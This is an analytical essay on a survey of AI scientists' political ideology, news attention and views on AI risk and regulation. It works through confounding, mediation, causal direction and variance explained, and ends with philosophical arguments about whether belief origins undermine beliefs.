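Someone who learns that liberal AI scientists perceive more risk may conclude that AI scientists hold their views on regulation because of their politics or the news they follow. That conclusion depends on five premises:

- The association between scientists' ideology or news attention and their views is real.
- It concerns their views on regulation, not just their expectations of AI.
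- No confounder produces it.
- Ideology and news attention influence views of AI, and not the other way round.
- The influence is large enough to matter.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. The second has hardly been tested among AI scientists, and the other three depend on assumptions that researchers can't check with a single survey.

### Could the association be due to chance?

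Most of the results are unlikely to be due to chance. Bao's models of perceived risk and perceived benefit contain 26 coefficients in total. If none of the predictors mattered, testing each coefficient at the 1 percent level would still produce at least one false positive in roughly a quarter of such analyses. Dividing the usual 5 percent threshold by 26 gives a stricter threshold of about 0.2 percent. Social ideology and political news attention meet it for perceived risk, and both kinds of ideology meet it for perceived benefit. Three other links that Bao treats as significant do not: economic ideology with perceived risk (p = 0.007), and attention to science news with both perceived risk (p = 0.006) and perceived benefit (p = 0.010).

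The result for political news is also more convincing because Bao predicted it. For ideology, Bao thought the direction was hard to predict and instead proposed a hypothesis about political extremes. The low response rate could still distort an association, even one that was predicted and highly significant.

### From perceived risk to views on regulation

Bao used ideology and attention to political news to predict perceived risk and benefit, so estimating their link to views on regulation takes two steps. The coefficient of political news attention for perceived risk is 0.16, and the correlation between perceived risk and finding the rules for AI applications sufficient is −0.33. Multiplying them gives −0.05. If political news influenced views on regulation only through perceived risk, a scientist one standard deviation more attentive to it would agree about 0.05 points less, on a five-point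 scale, that the rules are sufficient.

The same method gives a slightly larger figure for ideology, because ideology is also associated with perceived benefit. With the two ideology scales and both routes combined, being one standard deviation more conservative is associated with being about 0.08 standard deviations more satisfied with the rules.

Sampling error alone would put the estimate for political news between about −0.04 and −0.07, but the assumptions behind the estimate add much more uncertainty. The −0.33 is a simple correlation, so it may exaggerate how far a change in perceived risk would change someone's views on regulation. For example, distrust of technology companies may lead a scientist both to expect harm from AI and to think the rules too weak. Persuading that scientist that harm is less likely might not change their view of the rules. In *Public Opinion and the Rise of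 Digital Minds*, a study of the US public's support for AI regulation, Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) examined trust in government and AI companies alongside perceived risk. Bao's analyses of regulation include no measure of trust.

The estimate also leaves out any effect of ideology that doesn't pass through perceived risk or benefit. A conservative scientist may expect the same harms as a liberal colleague but think that a federal agency would make them worse. If this direct effect had a coefficient of 0.15, the total for ideology would be 0.23, nearly three times the estimate. A direct effect is a realistic possibility because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found signs of one among the US public.

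Finally, multiplying two averages assumes that perceived risk has a similar effect on everyone. Liberals who expect harm might want new laws, while conservatives who expect the same harm might prefer to let victims sue. A single correlation for all scientists would hide this difference.

### Confounders missing from the model

Bao's model of perceived risk controls for age, gender, two beliefs about science, four broad fields and the number of disciplines a scientist has worked with. It does not control for race, religion, employer or AI subfield, and the questionnaire had no question about nationality.

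Race is worth checking because it is related to the attitude classes. The published percentages imply that about 24 percent of white scientists were skeptical and 21 percent were supportive, compared with 14 percent and 27 percent of Asian scientists. Some of the Asian scientists probably grew up outside the United States. They may follow American politics less closely and understand "liberal" and "conservative" differently, so national background could influence ideology scores, news attention and views of AI. Bao does not report average ideology or news attention by race.

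To explain an association completely, however, a confounder must be strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome, because the product of those two correlations must roughly equal the association. To account for the coefficient of 0.16 between political news attention and perceived risk, it would need a correlation of about 0.4 with each (0.4 × 0.4). For social ideology, whose coefficient is 0.11 in absolute value, the correlations would need to be about 0.33. Being Asian has a correlation of only about −0.1 with being in the skeptical class, so race is unlikely to explain much by itself.

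Several confounders, each too weak to explain the 0.16 correlation alone, could explain it together. For example, four unrelated factors would account for all of it if each had a correlation of 0.2 with both news attention and perceived risk.

A general distrust of powerful organisations might be enough on its own to explain the link between news attention and perceived risk, since it could plausibly have a correlation of 0.4 with both.

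### Which way the influence runs

Bao surveyed each scientist once, so the data can't establish causality, and ideology, news attention and perceived risk may influence each other. Bao gives the same warnings in a separate analysis of whether AI scientists would use social science in their work.

Ideology probably influences views of AI more than the reverse. The average respondent was 45 and is likely to have formed political opinions before AI's social effects became a common topic. But a roboticist who becomes convinced that machines will replace most workers may start to favour higher taxes and a basic income, and so become more liberal on economic issues.

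The order of the survey questions may have had a similar effect. Scientists described their ideology after answering questions about inequality, discrimination and regulation. Someone who has just expressed great concern about racial discrimination may be more likely to tick "very liberal".

Bao's experiment with short articles offers a partial check because it came before the ideology questions. If thinking about AI's social effects makes people describe themselves as more liberal, the roughly half of the scientists who read about those effects should have lower ideology scores than the rest. Bao confirmed that the groups were similar in traits such as age, gender and field but does not report each group's ideology. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, since everyone had already answered the questions about AI.

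### How much the model explains

The full model accounts for 10.2 percent of the variance in perceived risk and 11.8 percent of the variance in perceived benefit. Bao added the predictors in blocks, and the table gives the percentage each block added.

| Block, in order of entry | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The other perception (benefit or risk) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Age and gender | 0.6 | 1.9 |
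| Values | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| News attention | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Professional factors | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.2 | 11.8 |

Percentages this small give little accuracy in predicting an individual's views. Someone who guessed the average perceived risk for every scientist would typically be wrong by 1.10 points, the standard deviation. With the full model, the typical error is 1.10 × √(1 − 0.102), or 1.04 points. Knowing a scientist's age, gender, values, news habits and field therefore improves the guess by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale.

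Ideology is only part of the values block, which also includes deference to scientific authority and the belief that science is the best way to understand the world and produce reliable knowledge. That belief has a coefficient of 0.22 for perceived benefit, more than twice that of either ideology scale. Judging by the coefficients, the two ideology scales account for about 2.5 percent of the variance in perceived risk and 3 percent in perceived benefit. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, by comparison, ideology explained 31 percent of the variance in the public's ratings of climate science.

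The order of entry also affects how much variance each block appears to explain. In an invented survey, ideology and type of work each have a correlation of 0.3 with perceived risk and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A regression gives both the same coefficient, 0.2, and together they explain 12 percent of the variance. Whichever one the researcher enters first accounts for 9 of those 12 percentage points and the other adds only 3, so the first appears three times as important.

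| Variance credited to | Ideology entered first | Work entered first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 9% | 3% |
| Work | 3% | 9% |
| Total | 12% | 12% |

Researchers often choose the order in which they enter variables according to what they think influences what, and they can reasonably disagree about it. Professional factors came last in the models of perceived risk and benefit. But in the analysis of who would use social science, Bao entered AI subfield, a professional factor, before values and news, and described this as the hypothesised order of causality.

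The order in which Bao entered the variables doesn't seem to hide a large effect of the four broad fields. Their simple correlations with perceived risk imply that they would explain only about 1 percent of the variance even if entered first. A bigger problem is that these fields don't capture work on AI ethics. The model omits that variable, which would explain about 1.7 percent of the variance by itself (0.13 squared), more than twice what all the professional factors add.

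Noise in the answers also makes the associations look weaker than they are. People choose imprecisely between "likely" and "very likely", or misjudge how much news they follow. A standard correction for noise in the measures of political news attention and perceived risk would raise the coefficient from 0.16 to about 0.20. Bao measured each kind of ideology with a single question, so the survey doesn't allow the same correction for ideology.

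### Differences between scientists and the view they share

Variance explained concerns the differences between scientists, so it does little to explain why most of them share a view. On average, they rated their agreement that the rules for AI applications are sufficient at 2.24, well below the neutral answer of 3. This could be because most of them are liberal.

If every scientist were moderate on both ideology scales, and ideology influenced views on regulation only through perceived risk and benefit, the average answer would rise to about 2.29. If ideology also influenced those views directly, the average would rise further. But for it to reach 3, ideology would have to explain nearly all the differences between scientists' answers. The liberal leaning of AI scientists is therefore a poor explanation for their general dissatisfaction with the rules in 2022.

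Ideology could matter more for an advisory panel, where individual differences average out. A new government might replace a large panel of liberal AI scientists with conservative ones, two steps away on both scales. By the same indirect estimate, the panel's average agreement that the rules are sufficient would then rise by about 0.16 points. That is noticeable, but much smaller than the 0.73-point gap between skeptical and supportive scientists.

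### When a control hides or creates an effect

Whether a control makes an estimate better or worse depends on how the variables influence one another. These are some of the plausible paths, with each arrow meaning "influences":

- Ideology → choice of field → perceived risk → view on regulation
- Ideology → news attention → perceived risk → view on regulation
- Ideology → view on regulation
- Upbringing → ideology, and upbringing → choice of field

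Upbringing is a confounder, so controlling for it would improve the estimate of ideology's effect. Ideology has some of its effect through field, news attention and perceived risk. These are mediators, and an estimate that controls for one leaves out the part of the effect that passes through it.

Suppose that ideology influences people's choice of work in the invented survey, where both have coefficients of 0.2. The total effect of ideology on perceived risk is then 0.2 directly plus 0.5 × 0.2 through work, or 0.3. A regression that controls for work leaves out a third of this effect. If people's work influences their ideology instead, the effect of ideology is only 0.2, and controlling for work is correct.

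The coefficients in a single regression can't all be read as total effects. Bao's model controls for news attention and field, so its coefficients for ideology exclude any effect ideology has through the news scientists follow or the field they work in. Controlling for ideology makes sense when estimating the effect of political news, because ideology may influence both news habits and perceived risk.

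Controlling for a mediator, such as perceived risk, can also create an association where there was no effect. For example, in an invented group of four scientists, one liberal and one conservative have seen an AI system fail, and one of each has not. Being liberal and having seen a failure each raise perceived risk by the same amount, but only the two who have seen a failure want stricter rules, so ideology has no effect on support. Controlling for perceived risk means comparing the two scientists who perceive the same risk, the liberal who has not seen a failure and the conservative who has. Only the conservative wants stricter rules, so ideology appears to affect support.

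| Scientist | Has seen a system fail | Perceived risk | Wants stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Yes | High | Yes |
| Liberal | No | Medium | No |
| Conservative | Yes | Medium | Yes |
| Conservative | No | Low | No |

Half of the liberals and half of the conservatives want stricter rules, so ideology makes no difference. But among scientists who perceive medium risk, the conservative wants stricter rules and the liberal doesn't. A conservative needs some other reason to be as worried as a liberal, and here that reason also leads to support for regulation.

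In a reanalysis of the Wisconsin data, adding perceived risk to a model of views on regulation would isolate the direct influence of ideology only if the model also included everything else that influences both perceived risk and views on regulation. A model without perceived risk does not have to meet this condition and is a better guide to ideology's total effect, provided that it controls for upbringing and other confounders.

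### Studies that would do better

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, would help establish the direction of influence. Researchers could recruit graduate students before they choose a specialism and question them every year. The researchers could then test whether ideology predicts later changes in views on regulation among students who started with the same views. They could also test whether views on AI predict later changes in ideology.

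A panel is especially useful for studying news attention, which may rise before an election and fall afterwards. Comparing the same scientists' answers at different times controls for stable confounders such as upbringing, but not for events that change several things at once, such as a surveillance scandal that makes scientists both follow politics and worry about AI. A panel is less useful for studying ideology, because few people change theirs much.

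Panels shrink as participants drop out. If 2,199 scientists joined and 60 percent of them continued after each round, about 790 would complete the third round. A standardised coefficient would then have to be at least 0.07 to be statistically significant, which is about the size of Bao's coefficient for economic ideology.

An experiment could test the effect of news more directly. Researchers might offer a random half of the scientists a free subscription to a political newspaper, then survey everyone some months later. Not everyone would read it, but because the offer was made at random, any systematic difference between the halves would be an effect of the offer.

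Such an experiment would need many participants. If the offer raised political news attention by half a point on the five-point scale and Bao's coefficient were entirely causal, perceived risk would rise by about 0.1 points. Researchers would need roughly 2,100 scientists in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. The indirect effect on views about the rules would be less than 0.03 points, and detecting that would take about 19,000 scientists in each half, or 38,000 in total, while Bao invited fewer than 30,000.

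More than 2,100 scientists took part in Bao's own experiment. Compared with the two control groups, those who read a call for collaboration attributed to a behavioural science journal thought their colleagues less likely to use social science, by 0.15 to 0.19 points on a five-point scale. A similar experiment could detect effects of that size, but not one of 0.03 points.

Researchers can't randomly assign ideology, but they can randomize whether scientists describe their politics before or after answering questions about regulation. If ideology predicts the answers better when the politics questions come first, it probably influences at least how scientists answer surveys. Experiments that attribute the same proposal to different political parties would test whether ideology also affects how scientists respond to a proposal's sponsor.

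Testing whether perceived risk affects scientists' views on regulation also requires an experiment. Researchers could show a random half of the scientists evidence that a hiring system rejects qualified women, then ask everyone whether the rules for such systems are sufficient. This could provide a causal estimate in place of the correlation of −0.33, at least for that kind of harm. It would also show whether liberals and conservatives draw different conclusions about regulation from the same evidence.

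### An influenced view can still be right

Even if these studies proved that ideology influences AI scientists' views on regulation, that would not show that those views are wrong. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. A scientist who tests a face recognition system because she distrusts the police can still measure its error rate correctly.

In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson call criticisms of this kind "etiological challenges". One of their examples is telling someone that they wouldn't support the Labour Party if trade unionists hadn't raised them.

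A more careful critic may use a debunking argument, which aims to show that someone should give up a belief, not that the belief is false. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes the usual form. The critic argues that some process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and that anyone who learns this about their own belief should abandon it. For example, people who learned that a virus had made them believe sunlight is extremely dangerous would have to stop relying on that belief, even though sunlight might really be dangerous.

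Ideology has far less power over AI scientists than this virus. Many conservatives in the Wisconsin sample perceived more risk than many liberals did, so other things, perhaps including evidence, must matter too. A critic can say only that ideology makes some beliefs a little more likely.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) offers a way to decide when a weaker influence should reduce someone's confidence. An influence is irrelevant if it affects a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Vavova starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that his choice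 of university seemed to explain what he believed.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in this position could keep their belief if they had good reasons for it, and count themselves lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova rejects this with an imaginary experiment in which people read data about pet therapy, become convinced that it works, and then learn that hidden images had primed half of them to misread the data. None of them can reasonably reply that pet therapy works and so they must have been in the lucky half, because that reply relies on the belief in doubt.

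Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Under a stricter rule, people would have to revise a belief unless they could independently show that they were reliable. Vavova considers this rule too demanding, because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once.

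Suppose a very liberal AI scientist learns that liberals tend to perceive more risk. Under Vavova's principle, she should set aside her evidence about AI's harms and ask whether she has other grounds to think that liberals misjudge them. If she considers her conservative colleagues equally competent, the disagreement gives her some reason to be less confident, because the two groups' average estimates of how likely the harms are can't both be right. But the association doesn't show which group is mistaken.

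Correcting for ideology would also change her view only slightly. Bao's coefficients predict an average perceived risk of 5.1 for very liberal scientists and 4.7 for moderates. If she adopted the moderates' average, she would still think the harms more than "somewhat likely". She also has no particular reason to treat moderates as unbiased, since their politics may influence them too.

Other evidence could give her a better reason to change her view or keep it. She should become less confident if liberals' past forecasts about AI had been less accurate than conservatives'. She would have less reason to doubt herself if conservative scientists who had studied police use of face recognition agreed with her.

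Some political influences on a view about regulation are relevant in Vavova's sense. A scientist's commitment to equality bears on how much economic growth she would give up to keep AI from widening inequality, though not on whether AI will widen it. A legislator with different priorities can reject her recommendation without thinking she is wrong about AI.

Any test based on the origins of beliefs has to apply to both sides. Schoenfield (2020) points out that in disputes of this kind, each side's social environment leads it to insist that the balance of considerations favours it. "Liberal scientists perceive more risk" and "conservative scientists perceive less risk" describe the same association, so using it to discredit the warnings would also discredit the reassurances. If political origins were enough to refute a belief, the belief that existing rules are sufficient and the belief that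 they are not would both be false, although one of them must be true.

A legislator who suspects bias could instead check whether a scientist applies the same standards of evidence to harms and benefits. Vavova notes that people can violate their own standards even if the same evidence can reasonably support different conclusions. A scientist does this by dismissing reports of discrimination as anecdotes while accepting a company's anecdotes about saved lives, or by doing the reverse. The legislator can detect either inconsistency without knowing how the scientist votes.
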